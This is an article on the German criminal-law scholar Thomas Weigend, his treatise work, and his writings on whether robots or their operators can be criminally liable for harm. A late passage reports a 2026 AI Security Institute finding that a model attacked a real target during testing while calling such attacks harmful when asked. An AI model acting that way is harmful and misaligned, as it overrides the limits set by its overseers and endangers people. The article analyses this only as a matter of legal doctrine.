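# Thomas Weigend: his career in criminal law and his work on liability for harm caused by AI

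## Career, the Jescheck/Weigend treatise, and comparative and international work

Thomas Weigend (born 1949) is a German scholar of criminal law who taught at the University of Cologne for thirty years. German lawyers know him mainly as co-author of a large treatise on the general part of criminal law, the rules on acts, intent, negligence, culpability and participation that apply to all offences. He has also written on criminal procedure, foreign legal systems and international criminal law. Since 2014 a small share of his work has dealt with who, if anyone, deserves punishment when a machine that learns from experience injures or kills someone. He and his co-authors approach this question with concepts that German jurists had debated long before such machines existed.

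### Career

Weigend took his doctorate at the University of Freiburg and completed his Habilitation there, the second thesis that qualifies a German scholar for a chair. According to *Thomas Weigend*, a biographical note from Duncker & Humblot, the publisher of the treatise, he taught criminal law and criminal procedure at Cologne from 1986 to 2016. He also headed the university's institute for foreign and international criminal law. He held that post when he and Sabine Gleß (Gless in English), a professor of criminal law at Basel, published *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* (2014), "Intelligent Agents and Criminal Law", the earliest of his articles on learning machines. It appeared in the Zeitschrift für die gesamte Strafrechtswissenschaft (ZStW), where Weigend was one of seven editors in 2014.

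He has been a visiting professor at Bologna, Leuven, New York University, Tokyo, Peking University and the China University of Political Science and Law, among others; a bookseller's note, Alibris' *Thomas Weigend*, also lists Chicago. He has published seven books and, according to Girona Evidence Week's *Thomas Weigend*, more than 250 articles and chapters. A handful of these publications are about AI.

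Weigend's colleagues wanted to hold a symposium on his work for his seventieth birthday. According to Hoven and Kubiciel (2020), in *Thomas Weigend und die Zukunftsperspektiven der Strafrechtswissenschaft*, he did not want to be the centre of it, and the organisers persuaded him to accept a compromise under which the panels would follow the fields he had worked in but the speakers would discuss the future of those fields. Another participant supplemented or replied to each paper. Hoven and Kubiciel edited the resulting volume. The programme also covered machines, and Kubiciel's own paper, *Die Veränderung des Strafrechts durch die Digitalisierung der Lebenswelt* (2020), cited the 2014 article before turning to a different problem, the automated enforcement of law.

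Hoven and Kubiciel saw no sign that he meant to retire from scholarship. They mention his recent work on sexual offences, sentencing, corporate crime and autonomous agents, and his role as spokesman of the Kriminalpolitischer Kreis, a circle of criminal law professors who comment on legislation. Digital Justice Center's *Thomas Weigend* describes his six-day visit to Wrocław, Poland, where he met doctoral students, discussed a joint project on comparative criminal law and gave an open lecture on criminal liability "of and for" automated weapons systems.

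### The treatise and its fifth edition

The special part of the German Criminal Code lists the offences, and the general part sets out the rules they share, such as when an attempt is punishable, what counts as self-defence, and who is a perpetrator rather than a helper. Hans-Heinrich Jescheck, a Freiburg professor who directed the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law, wrote the *Lehrbuch des Strafrechts: Allgemeiner Teil* ("Textbook of Criminal Law: General Part") on those shared rules. He said in the first preface that he had the idea between 1954 and 1959, when he sat on the commission preparing a new code and wanted a book that would bridge the existing law and the future law.

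The reform took longer than Jescheck expected. The first edition appeared in 1969, but the new general part took effect only on 1 January 1975, so he had to describe a law in transition in two editions. Bosch and Rinceanu's bibliography of Jescheck's work lists five editions, which grew from 667 pages in 1969 to 1,029 in 1996. Spanish jurists translated the third and fourth, and a Japanese translation of the fifth was in preparation when it appeared.

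Weigend joined *Lehrbuch des Strafrechts* as co-author with that fifth edition, and the preface names him as the person who will continue the work (Jescheck and Weigend, 1996). Seven years of new statutes, judgments and literature had made a complete revision necessary. Jescheck and Weigend kept the book's comparative approach and strengthened it in places. They added Belgium to the countries covered throughout, partly because it was about to reform its criminal law. They reduced East German law, which Jescheck had once given its own chapter, to occasional retrospective references.

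Jescheck and Weigend do not say who wrote which part of the treatise. In their acknowledgements, they thank assistants in Cologne for preparing the revision of the third part, on punishment and other sanctions, and a student in Freiburg for reading the drafts of the introduction and the first two parts. This weakly suggests that Weigend was responsible for the law of sanctions and Jescheck for the theory of crime. The passages of the treatise that Weigend and his co-authors cite in 2014 and 2016 all come from the second part, so it would be rash to read them as his personal doctrine.

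Jescheck set out his own convictions in the preface of 1988. He believed that the principle of culpability, above all, had to last. To him, it meant seeing the offender as a human being with a character and a fate, not merely as the point where factors of attribution end. He also held to a view of wrongdoing that starts from the will steering outward events.

### How German lawyers analyse a crime

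Jescheck and Weigend organize the theory of crime as a sequence of questions. A lawyer asks whether there was an act, then whether it was wrongful, and then whether the person who did it was culpable, moving to the next question only if the answer is yes.

Scholars disagree about how to define an act, although it is usually easy to tell whether a human defendant has acted. Under the older causal theory, any willed movement of the body is an act. Under the social theory, the movement must also have some bearing on other people. Under the "final" theory, which Hans Welzel made famous, an act is behaviour that a person steers toward a goal. Under all three, a man whom someone else throws at a third person has not acted, even though he hits the victim. Jescheck and Weigend discuss sanctions against companies in the same chapter as the definition of an act, because a company has neither a body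 nor a will in the ordinary sense.

Conduct is wrongful if it fits the statutory description of an offence and nothing justifies it. Suppose a passer-by smashes the window of a parked car to free a baby from the heat. She damages another person's property, which fits the description of an offence, but the emergency justifies her conduct, so she has done nothing legally wrong. Self-defence and consent are also justifications. The treatise counts permitted risk as one too, the idea that some dangerous conduct is lawful even though it may cause harm.

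Culpability (*Schuld*) is the personal blameworthiness that German law requires before anyone may be punished. If an eight-year-old smashes a window out of spite, the act is wrongful and the owner may resist it, but no court can convict the child. Nor can a court convict an adult who, because of severe mental illness, could not understand that the act was wrong or could not control it. Under culpability, Jescheck and Weigend also cover people who could not have known that their conduct was forbidden, and people who broke the law under pressure so great that the law excuses them. An excuse frees the person from blame but, unlike a justification, does not make the conduct lawful.

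The account so far concerns intentional offences. The treatise covers negligence, which means causing foreseeable harm by failing to take due care, in a separate chapter. German courts may punish negligence only where a statute says so, as the criminal code does for killing and bodily injury. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) give the tests in English in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* The defendant must have been able to foresee the harm and must have failed to exercise the care needed to avert it, and the harm must be attributable to the defendant.

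Gleß and Weigend illustrate foreseeability with a hidden wire connected to a bomb. Someone who touches the wire and sets off the explosion has physically caused the harm, but she cannot be punished if she had no reason to suspect the danger. Due care is also limited to what a person is able to do, so a train driver who sees a child on the tracks but cannot stop in time is not negligent. Gleß and Weigend note that anyone who can foresee that an act may injure others normally breaches the duty of care by going ahead. But the law of negligence, they add, cannot require people to give up every act that might prove risky, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding how much risk to allow.

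The treatise divides these questions between wrongdoing and culpability. Wrongdoing depends on a general standard of what care the situation required and whether the result was foreseeable. A court assessing culpability then asks whether this defendant, with these abilities, could recognise the duty and meet it. A surgeon who operates while feverish may fall short of the general standard, but a court would still have to ask what that surgeon could have noticed or done.

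Attribution, the least familiar of the tests, is the legal judgment that a harmful result counts as a particular person's doing, which requires more than having caused it. Gless and colleagues give the example of a driver who carelessly injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian is taken to hospital and dies when an arsonist sets the building on fire. The driver is a cause of the death, because without the accident the pedestrian would not have been there, but the death counts as the arsonist's doing and the driver is liable only for the injury. Gless and colleagues think the death might not count as the driver's doing even if the driver had meant to kill, though they call that case much closer.

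However, a second person's intervention does not always relieve the first of liability. Gleß and Weigend point to the case that followed the Winnenden school shooting, in which the Federal Court of Justice dealt with the owner of an unsecured gun. Someone who leaves a firearm within another person's reach can be guilty of negligent homicide if that person foreseeably shoots somebody, because the rules on locking guns away exist to prevent this. If the other person had used the pistol as a club, the owner could argue that a different risk had come true. The arsonist and the gunman both act of their own free will, so the second person's free will cannot by itself relieve the first of liability. Liability depends on whether the danger that the first person created is the one that materialised. Gless and colleagues concede that the limits are far from clear.

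These are the two points on which the articles about machines cite the treatise. In 2014 Gleß and Weigend cite its overview of the theories of action, and in 2016 Gless, Silverman and Weigend cite that overview again, along with the rule about intervening events. Each time, they cite it alongside other standard works, such as Claus Roxin's treatise or Ingeborg Puppe's commentary. The citations are to common ground in German doctrine, so they are not evidence that Weigend was applying a theory of his own.

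German law punishes a person for failing to prevent harm only if that person had a special legal duty to step in, as a parent has toward a child. Weigend wrote the section on such omissions in the *Leipziger Kommentar*, a multi-volume commentary on the German criminal code, and he cites that section in both articles when discussing the duties of manufacturers whose products turn out to be dangerous.

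### Procedure and foreign law

Hoven and Kubiciel write that comparative law runs through all of Weigend's research, and it shows most clearly in his work on how criminal cases may end without a full trial. A German prosecutor who has enough evidence must in principle bring charges, and the court must establish the truth on its own initiative, whatever the parties want. American prosecutors have great freedom to choose their cases and settle most of them through plea bargaining. Yet German law has long let prosecutors drop minor cases, sometimes in return for a payment, and German judges were already offering lighter sentences in exchange for confessions before parliament regulated the practice in 2009.

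Weigend was early to study negotiated criminal justice, publishing on the American model in 1982 and a book-length comparison of negotiated elements in foreign criminal procedure in 1990. He published an article on prosecutorial discretion in 1997. Hoven and Kubiciel draw three questions from this work: whether procedure can do without some of its principles, what part truth plays in a verdict, and whether "negotiated justice" (*abgesprochene Gerechtigkeit*) is possible. Bargaining is a problem in German law because a court that has promised leniency for a confession has little reason to test it, yet still has a duty to find the truth.

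His other major subject in procedure is the victim. He published a long article on it in 1984 and the book *Deliktsopfer und Strafverfahren* ("Crime Victims and Criminal Procedure") in 1989. Hoven and Kubiciel connect this work with a theoretical problem he took up between the two, how an offence's effect on an individual relates to its effect on society. If a crime is above all a breach of public order, the injured person is little more than a witness. But it is hard to explain why the state should run the case alone if the crime is above all a wrong done to that person.

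Weigend studied American criminal justice over many research visits and described trends in American policy as early as 1978. Hoven and Kubiciel value this knowledge all the more because they see German policy drifting toward the American slogan "tough on crime". In a 2013 essay, Weigend wrote that he feared German criminal policy might one day aim to secure undisturbed harmony instead of freedom.

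Weigend also takes a comparative approach in his 2016 article with Gless and Silverman. They use German law as their main case because its doctrine, rooted in nineteenth-century idealist philosophy, makes it hard to punish anything but human beings. They reason that if criminal responsibility for robots can fit into that system, it should fit into any other. This is a sensible way to choose a test case, but the inference goes a bit far, since another legal system may have obstacles that Germany lacks.

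### Who counts as a perpetrator in international criminal law

Weigend also used comparative law as a foundation for international criminal law, a field that Hoven and Kubiciel credit him with having advanced decisively. An international court that tries a commander for war crimes needs a general part, with rules on intent and joint action, but has no long national tradition to draw on, so its judges borrow from national legal systems.

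One idea they borrow comes from the German law of perpetration. In the treatise, Jescheck and Weigend set out the doctrine of control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*), under which the perpetrator is the person who controls the course of events, while instigators and helpers only contribute to someone else's crime. Control can be joint, as when robbers divide the roles in a common plan and carry it out together. It can also be indirect, as when a doctor commits a killing through an unsuspecting nurse by having her inject poison.

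The nurse in that example is innocent, and for a long time lawyers thought this was essential, because someone who is fully responsible cannot be another person's tool. Roxin disagreed in the 1960s. He argued that the head of a hierarchical organisation can be sure that an order to kill will be carried out, because if one subordinate refuses, another will take their place. The head therefore controls the crime even though the person who shoots is also guilty. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice relied on this idea to convict members of the East German leadership over killings at the border, and in 2008 judges of the International Criminal Court used it in the case against the Congolese militia leaders Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui.

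Weigend wrote about both forms of control in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*. His 2008 article deals with intent, mistake of law and joint perpetration in the Court's decision to send Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, to trial. In 2011 he wrote about perpetration through an organisation, which he described in the subtitle as a German concept with an "unexpected career". The surprise is understandable, since Roxin had devised the theory with the Nazi state in mind and German scholars were still disputing it when judges in The Hague began to use it.

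### The writings on AI

In the first article, published in 2014 and thirty-one pages long in German, Gless and Weigend consider both the machine and the people behind it as possible offenders. Emily Silverman, a senior researcher at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg and a specialist in comparative and American criminal law, joined them for the 2016 article in English, which concentrates on self-driving cars. A Turkish translation of the 2016 article has since appeared. Both articles list the names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed what. The material on product liability may have come from Gless, since both articles draw on one she published in 2013 on criminal product liability.

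After that Weigend wrote on the subject alone. Hoven and Kubiciel list a 2017 article he wrote for the online journal ZIS alongside the 2014 one, under the question of whether offences can be attributed to autonomous agents. In 2023 he published on autonomous weapon systems, again in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*. His chapter *Forms of Robot Liability* appeared in 2024 in a Cambridge University Press volume on people and robots. In *Mapping the Field*, their introduction to that volume, Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) summarise the chapter as an analysis of the looming "responsibility gap" and of corporate criminal responsibility as a way to cover harm from AI devices.

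Weigend, a specialist in procedure and comparative law, took up the subject of robots at sixty-five. He gives no personal reason for this in the articles of 2014 and 2016, and none has turned up elsewhere. In 2014, he and Gleß noted that scholars of private law had already worked on liability for such machines, while the discussion in criminal law was only beginning.

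## Whether a robot can be a criminal offender

Gleß and Weigend open their 2014 article with a case about Google's autocomplete function. The wife of a former German president took legal action because the function added words such as "prostitution" and "escort service" when users typed in her name. The software had processed users' queries by general rules, and no one at the company had picked those words for her. A newspaper wrote that the algorithm was to blame. A criminal court could reach the same conclusion only if the machine had acted, was culpable, and could be punished in some way.

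### Which machines are in question

A pocket calculator is a closed system because its developer has determined what data it can take in and how it processes them. A robotic lawnmower is more open because its sensors pick up varied data from outside, but it processes them by rules the developer has permanently fixed. Gleß and Weigend call a system intelligent if it looks for patterns in the data, reacts to them without human direction and stores the results for later decisions. A search engine does this in a simple way when it records which suggestions users accept. A self-driving car does it in a far more complex way, and its developer can neither predict with certainty how it will behave at a busy junction nor fully reconstruct its behaviour afterwards.

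Even intelligent systems seemed rather limited in 2014. If a programmer barred autocomplete from adding "prostitution" or "escort service" to a certain name, the system would not readily exclude "call girl" too, because it could not extend a rule by analogy as people do.

Courts have tried non-humans before. In 1474 a court in Basel condemned a cockerel to death for laying an egg from which a basilisk was expected to hatch. Historians disagree about the purpose of such trials. Some point to the farmer's right to kill stray livestock that did damage, others to protection against the devil or to the belief that an animal that harmed people had upset God's order. The trials ended with the Enlightenment. A legal system can evidently punish things other than people, but whether it makes sense to do so is a harder question.

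### Whether a robot acts

Whether a robot can be a criminal offender depends on the theory of action used. The causal theory requires only a willed movement, and it counts almost any movement as willed unless it is a reflex or controlled from outside. A vacuum cleaner or an ordinary car fails this test because a person controls it. A self-driving car passes, so Gleß and Weigend conclude that it can act in the causal sense. They find the theory harder to apply to a search engine, which has no body to move.

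The final theory gives a different result because it requires a goal. An armed drone can work out for itself how to find and attack enemy targets, but people give it the mission. Whether it makes its own judgments along the way or only picks among options its programming provides, it does not set its own goals. To do that, Gleß and Weigend argue, it would at least have to know what it was doing and that its conduct could affect other people's lives.

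Gless and colleagues later described this as a choice between a "thick" definition of an act, which includes setting goals autonomously, and a "thin" one, which covers any physical movement that another agent has not conclusively determined. Facts about the machine cannot settle which definition the law should use.

### Whether a robot can be culpable

In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice held that the law may blame people because they are made for free, responsible, moral self-determination and so, once morally mature, can decide for the law and against wrongdoing. A machine that carries out tasks according to its programming does not fit that description.

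The court's reasoning has roots in earlier philosophy. John Locke tied personhood to consciousness of one's own past, since someone who recognises earlier acts as their own can answer for them. Immanuel Kant held that people know they are free, and so know they could have refrained from a wrong. He took conscience as proof of this. In a tradition that goes back to Hegel, a person is someone who can bear rights and duties in society. Gleß and Weigend thought that the robots of 2014 met none of these descriptions. A robot might learn and surprise its maker, but it could not become aware of its own freedom or understand itself as having rights and duties.

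Gleß and Weigend point out that German scholars had largely given up the idea that courts trace events in the brain when they find someone culpable. This weakens the argument for robot culpability from brain research, which is that people seem closer to programmed machines if causes beyond anyone's control also produce human choices. A finding of culpability rests on what society expects of people and on the freedom it ascribes to them. Günther Jakobs's functional theory goes further, placing culpability on whoever counts as the responsible author of the conflict that the crime has caused and holding that punishing that person restores trust in the norm.

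Gleß and Weigend think a machine does not qualify even under such a theory, because society cannot ascribe culpability at will without putting the purpose of criminal law at risk. At a minimum, whoever is blamed must be able to judge their own past decisions by an ethical standard, or in everyday terms, to have a good or a bad conscience. Otherwise no one can respond to the blame. Gless and colleagues add that a young child or a person with a severe mental illness does not challenge the validity of a law by breaking it, since neither is taking part in an argument about what is right. The state may restrain them if they are dangerous, and it may restrain a machine, but blame would serve little purpose.

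Gleß and Weigend accept that society ascribes culpability, but they also say that the recipient must actually have a particular capacity. Most of the later dispute is about this requirement.

### The delivery drone

They test the idea on a drone that delivers parcels. Its operator wants a package to arrive before 5 p.m., but also wants the drone to respect noise limits and people's privacy, and so gives it detailed rules, such as not flying low over hospitals or penthouse flats. The drone earns bonus points for keeping a rule and penalty points for breaking one, with more penalty points for more serious breaches. The system totals the points after each delivery. A drone that has flown over two hospitals to save time receives a heavy penalty, and next time it takes a somewhat longer route to spare the patients the noise.

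Gleß and Weigend concede that people could call the drone guilty if it flew over several hospitals anyway, but they doubt that this would help to settle the conflict between fast delivery and the patients' need for rest. Calling it guilty would make sense only if the points did for the drone what moral self-assessment and self-control do for a human being. The law would also have to loosen its requirement that an offender be able to see that the act was wrong, so that it would be enough for the drone to be able to recognise the conduct as undesirable and therefore rate it negatively "internally".

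A drone might fly over a hospital because it gains more points for punctual delivery than it loses for crossing the site. The penalty is then one more factor in its calculation, like a headwind or a low battery. People sometimes treat rules this way too, as when a driver counts a parking fine as part of the cost of a trip, but the driver can also understand the objection that the space was for disabled people. The points system, as Gleß and Weigend describe it, does not give the drone a comparable understanding of why the flight was wrong. They mention research, then in its infancy, on building ethical rules into machines, but thought that programming moral decisions was still a long way off.

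### Whether a robot can be punished

Gleß and Weigend conclude that even a culpable robot could not be punished, because it could not experience a punishment as one. A fine would mean little to a drone that owns nothing, or at least cannot understand that it owns anything, and in practice the operator or a liability fund would pay. A court could order the drone destroyed or completely reprogrammed. This might look like the death penalty to people, but it would not affect the drone in the same way as long as it had no will to live. People may see a robot's destruction as censure of what it did, but the robot cannot understand it that way.

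Engineers would therefore have to build a machine that associates certain changes in its surroundings with moral disapproval of its earlier conduct. In 2014 the two authors considered this far off but not impossible. They tied their conclusions to the state of the technology and to the traditional German idea of a person. Gless and colleagues likewise limited their statements to intelligent agents "as we know them in 2016". They wrote that lawyers might have to rethink the question of personhood if machines acquired self-reflection and something like a conscience.

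### The case for robot offenders

Gabriel Hallevy, one of the earliest writers to take the idea seriously, has defended the direct criminal liability of AI systems since 2010. He argues that an offence consists of outward conduct and a mental element, and that a machine that takes in and processes facts can have knowledge in the legal sense, even without a conscience. This argument avoids the difficulty by leaving out culpability, which German law treats as a constitutional condition of punishment.

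In *Guilty Robots?*, Simmler and Markwalder (2018) respond to the German position on its own terms. An earlier version of their article appeared in 2017 in the same journal as Gleß and Weigend's. They start from the fact that nobody can prove that humans have free will either. Courts still convict people, because people treat one another as free in everyday life. Simmler and Markwalder hold that this freedom is real as a social fact, and that personhood is also a social fact. On this view, a society also decides whether an offender must have a conscience.

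Simmler and Markwalder distinguish two ways people respond when an expectation fails. Passengers whose coins are swallowed by a ticket machine learn to use another machine, but if a clerk pockets their change, they go on expecting clerks to be honest and want someone to insist on it. The second kind of expectation is normative, and in their view criminal law exists to keep such expectations stable. A robot could therefore be guilty once people stopped just adjusting to its failures and began to hold it to the law, so that leaving a breach unanswered would weaken the norm. They do not think this has happened. Given the technology of the time, they write, nobody would declare a robot guilty, because nobody recognises it as an equal. They also insist that a guilty mind would still be required, though courts would ascribe it from outward signs, as they think courts already do with people.

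On this account, punishment matters for its message to everyone else, so the offender need not be able to feel it. Criminologists have argued for decades over whether punishment deters the individual offender, and Simmler and Markwalder point out that the law could not function if a conviction made sense only when the penalty affected the person convicted.

Simmler and Markwalder accuse Gleß and Weigend of clinging to the idealist picture of the person. The charge fits the passages on Locke and Kant better than those on culpability, where Gleß and Weigend rely on social ascription. The main disagreement is whether a robot must meet some minimum condition before culpability can be ascribed to it. Simmler and Markwalder agree that ascription is not arbitrary, but they set the limit by what people can credibly expect of a robot, whatever goes on inside it.

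Other writers make a more practical case for holding robots criminally liable. Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, argues that there may be no human sufficiently at fault for what a robot does, and that robot liability could help to identify the people who are culpable and encourage those who deal with robots to police themselves. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the law could treat some systems as having the functional equivalent of the reasoning by which a person shows insufficient regard for others. They think that punishing such systems could deter and could express condemnation. Although they show that the idea can be made coherent, they reject it because it could have significant drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the rules that apply to people.

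### What the public thinks

If culpability depends on what people expect of robots, surveys are relevant. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) ran two studies with a total of 3,559 participants, comparing views on legal personhood for machines with views on existing forms of liability. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not ascribe any mental state to them. According to Weigend's summary of the results in *Forms of Robot Liability*, many participants also realised that punishing a machine cannot achieve the normal purposes of punishment.

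This gives Simmler and Markwalder less support than it first seems to. Their argument requires people to see the robot as a competent participant who has defied a norm, but the respondents in these studies wanted punishment without seeing the robot that way.

The philosophers Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart examined whether people blame robots because they are willing to ascribe guilty mental states to them, according to DSI's *New Publication*, a notice from the Digital Society Initiative at the University of Zurich. The notice includes a warning that such blame might let owners, users and designers escape responsibility. Gleß and Weigend had raised a similar legal concern in 2014, writing that even imperfect responsibility on the machine's part might relieve a human in the background. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam suggest that people do punish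 machines for wrongdoing but get less of a sense of justice from it than from punishing human offenders. If so, a verdict against a robot may be a poor way to reassure the public that a norm still holds.

### Weigend's reply

Weigend returned to the question in 2024 in *Forms of Robot Liability*, which he wrote alone. He calls Simmler and Markwalder's argument probably the most sophisticated one yet in favour of robot offenders, and he admits that he can hardly disprove a claim about the future. But he finds it unlikely that people will hold normative expectations of robots and want sanctions when robots fail to meet them. He also objects to the word "criminal". He argues that censure, moral blame and retribution belong to human beings, and that talk of criminal sanctions looks old-fashioned in a purely functional system.

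Simmler and Markwalder could accept much of that. They think the most promising long-term course may be to give up the traditional reproach altogether, for human offenders as well, and look for something else that keeps norms stable. Weigend's objection therefore counts only against those who want to add robots to criminal law without otherwise changing it.

Weigend spends more effort on the comparison with companies. Many countries convict corporations, which, like robots, have no conscience, because it is often impossible to find the individual at fault when a large organisation causes harm. The same reason applies to robots. The corporate offender is an acknowledged legal fiction, and if that fiction is useful, there is an argument for extending it to robots.

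Weigend answers that a corporation has people in it, and its governing bodies can make free decisions. A penalty can deter its managers, and the company can compensate victims and improve the way it runs its business. A robot can do none of this, although engineers may improve its performance by reprogramming or retraining it. Today's robots also cannot feel punished or connect what happens to them with something they did wrong, though Weigend allows that their "grandchildren" might.

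The reply is sound but limited. Weigend himself doubts that a company is a fit object of moral blame, so he cannot be using the conscience test to distinguish companies from robots. The difference is that a sentence against a company reaches people who can understand it and act on it, whereas a sentence against a robot does so only if it really falls on the owner or the manufacturer. In that case, it would be more honest to proceed against them directly. Weigend adds that this does not rule out robot offenders for ever, but the example of the corporation is not enough to justify them now.

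### The German debate in 2026

Most German authors reach the same result as Weigend. *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck* (Spilgies, 2026) reviews Quarck's 2025 book on AI in criminal law doctrine. Spilgies reports that the prevailing opinion and most of the recent monographs, including a 2025 book by Simmler, reject liability of AI itself, both under present law and as a reform. He names two works that take the opposite view, a 2025 study by Möllenbeck that calls for a "machine criminal law" and Quarck's book, a doctoral thesis that received the highest grade at Kiel.

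Quarck wants to give the status of an electronic person to "strong" AI, meaning systems with human-like abilities, which he expects to be decades away. He argues from the responsibility gap, which arises when an autonomous machine causes serious harm but nobody is liable because all the humans involved took due care. He fears that trust in the law would erode if there were no response at all.

Spilgies objects that this assumes what Quarck has to prove. By the same reasoning, one could demand punishment for children. A harmful event damages trust in a norm only if people already see whoever caused it as able to defy the norm, and at present they see only humans that way. Spilgies also reads Quarck as wavering over whether guilt is an inner state or something society ascribes. To establish a robot's guilt, Quarck treats its behaviour as undetermined, but when discussing sanctions he praises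 how effectively it could be reprogrammed.

Near the end of the book, Quarck doubts whether a sanction against AI would be a criminal penalty, since a machine is not an equal member of the community, and he considers preventive measures instead. Spilgies, a severe reviewer, emphasises this doubt. It is still striking in a book that defends robot punishment, because Gleß and Weigend had said in 2014 that a machine without a conscience could only be subject to measures against danger.

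### Which premises have aged

Those early conclusions rested on technology that has since changed a great deal. A current language model told to keep "prostitution" away from someone's name can easily work out that it should avoid "call girl" too, so machines no longer differ from people in being unable to extend a rule by analogy. In 2014, moral programming looked remote because developers seemed to need to translate morality into formal rules first. They now train models on human writing and human feedback instead, and the models can discuss whether a course of action is right.

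In one respect, the thin definition of an act has become harder to apply. Many of the most capable systems work entirely through software, writing code or sending messages, and like the search engine, they have no body. To say that they act, a court would have to define an act without requiring bodily movement.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that a model that had attacked a real target during a test often described such attacks as harmful when researchers asked it separately. Gleß and Weigend wrote long before such models existed, so applying their tests to this one is an extrapolation. The model seems to meet the first half of the standard they adapted for the drone, since it can identify the conduct as undesirable. The fact that it attacked anyway does not count against its culpability, because human offenders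 usually know that they are breaking the law, and the law blames them more for it.

The second half is harder to establish. A model's answer to a researcher's question does not show that the same assessment influenced what the model chose to do. It is even weaker evidence that the model has a conscience in Gleß and Weigend's sense, meaning that it can look back on the attack as its own and find fault with itself, because a model could produce a fluent apology without that ability.

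Punishment is a separate problem. Developers can retrain a model after it has caused harm, and it may behave better afterwards, but the drone also behaves better after a bad score. For retraining to count as punishment in the sense of the 2014 article, the model would have to understand it as disapproval of what it had done, and there is no accepted way to tell whether it does.

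## Who is liable when a self-driving car injures someone

As long as the car itself cannot be punished, a prosecutor has to look at the people who programmed, built or sold it, or who were responsible for using it. Gleß and Weigend call all of them operators (*Betreiber*). What an operator can be blamed for depends mainly on whether they intended the harm.

### Deliberate misuse

Gleß and Weigend treat an engineer who programs a car to run down cyclists as the direct perpetrator of an intentional crime, like a commander who sends a drone to kill civilians. Both have used the machine as a tool, and its intelligence makes no difference. In their view, the same applies to an operator who knows that a planned use may cause a particular harm and accepts it.

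A manufacturer also knows that some of its cars will hurt somebody one day, but this knowledge is much vaguer because it concerns no particular trip or victim. Gleß and Weigend deal with such unwanted accidents under negligence, which raises most of the difficulties.

### The dirty traffic sign

Suppose a self-driving car cannot properly read a slightly dirty "give way" sign, drives on and injures a cyclist who had the right of way. Whether the operator is guilty of negligent bodily injury depends on foreseeability, due care and attribution.

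The operator will say that nobody could have foreseen this mistake, because the car interpreted the sign by itself. Gleß and Weigend concede that an engineer may discover only after several accidents that a car misses such signs in certain light or weather. They see two opposite conclusions. Either the operator of a learning machine is never negligent, because its mistakes cannot be predicted, or the operator must expect anything, so every kind of harm is foreseeable.

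Gleß and Weigend reject the first conclusion with the example of a zoo director who lets a tiger out. If the tiger bites a passer-by, the director cannot argue in defence that wild animals are unpredictable, since that is why they are kept in cages. The same applies to someone who releases a machine that cannot be fully controlled. They therefore accept the second conclusion, so foreseeability no longer prevents a conviction.

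The comparison with a loose tiger is imperfect, because everyone knows what a tiger is likely to do and nobody gains from its release, while the maker of a self-driving car knows only that some mistake will happen somewhere. In *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020), Susanne Beck, a professor of criminal law in Hannover, argues that as machines become more autonomous, it becomes easier to foresee in the abstract that they will injure someone but harder to foresee how. If the abstract possibility were enough for liability, anyone who made or used such a machine would run a high risk of punishment. Beck wants courts to consider how probable, serious and specific the danger was.

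Gleß and Weigend also want to limit liability, but they do it at the next step, due care.

### What care the producer owes

The leading German case on dangerous products is the *Lederspray* judgment of 1990. People who had used a leather spray reported breathing difficulties, and some became seriously ill, but the firm's managers decided against a recall. The Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions for bodily injury, although nobody had established which ingredient had caused the harm.

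Under the rules that Gless and Weigend derive from this case law, a producer may sell only products that meet the current state of science and technology and have been adequately tested. After the sale, the producer must keep track of customers' experience, warn them of unexpected dangers and, if necessary, recall the product. Gless has described the duty to recall as a dormant duty that takes effect when reports of harm arrive. Although selling the car was lawful, the producer must keep monitoring the increased risk because it created that risk for its own profit. According to Gless and colleagues, a producer who knows of the danger and does nothing may even be guilty of intentional injury or homicide.

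The order of the accidents therefore matters. If the manufacturer tested the car thoroughly and saw no sign of trouble, it may have done nothing wrong when the first cyclist is hit. If it has ignored five reports of missed signs, a cyclist hit after that has a much stronger case. *Lederspray* also suggests that prosecutors would not have to explain what went wrong in the car's software. They could rely on evidence that the company went on selling the cars after they had repeatedly missed signs.

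However, applying in full the duty not to expose others to uncontrollable risks would force useful machines off the market, because testing cannot rule out every mistake by a car that learns. Gleß and Weigend think it would be unfair for society to enjoy the benefits of such cars while using criminal law to put the entire risk on the operator. Gless and colleagues add that ordinary cars are dangerous too. In 2014, 3,377 people died in traffic accidents in Germany, mostly because of human error, and nobody prosecutes manufacturers merely for selling cars that people drive badly.

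### Whether the car's decision releases the operator

Even a careless operator might argue that the injury was the car's doing. When a car suddenly swerves onto the pavement, it can look to a bystander as if the car decided to. On this view, the car intervened between the operator's carelessness and the injury, like the arsonist at the hospital.

Gleß and Weigend reply that a machine without a will of its own cannot intervene in this way. They add that even if machines acquired a will, the law should hold the negligent operator liable until machines could be punished too, because otherwise nobody would answer for even the gravest harm. Gless and colleagues also give a more practical reason: what looks like a whim of the car may be the result of bad programming.

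Beck is less sure. In her example, a taxi driver watches a film while the car drives itself. The sensors miss a white lorry in bright sunlight, and the car hits it, then seriously injures a pedestrian. She cites estimates that a person only supervising an automated car needs 6 to 26 seconds to take over. People use these systems so that they don't have to pay constant attention, and she thinks it unconvincing to attribute every mistake to a user who had little real control. The case for attributing the result to the user weakens as the machine becomes harder to overrule.

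Gleß and Weigend disagree with Beck partly because their arguments apply to different people. Gleß and Weigend mostly have manufacturers in mind, who had months to test the car, whereas Beck's argument is strongest for a passenger who had seconds to react. The 2014 article makes this difference harder to see by calling both manufacturers and passengers "operators".

### When a danger becomes normal

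Harm can also fail to be attributable to a person because it was an ordinary risk of life. Gless and colleagues imagine that D persuades V to walk in the forest, where a tree falls and kills V. The death is not attributable to D, even if D secretly hoped for it. If accidents involving self-driving cars were also considered an ordinary risk of life, the cars' operators would not be responsible for every accident.

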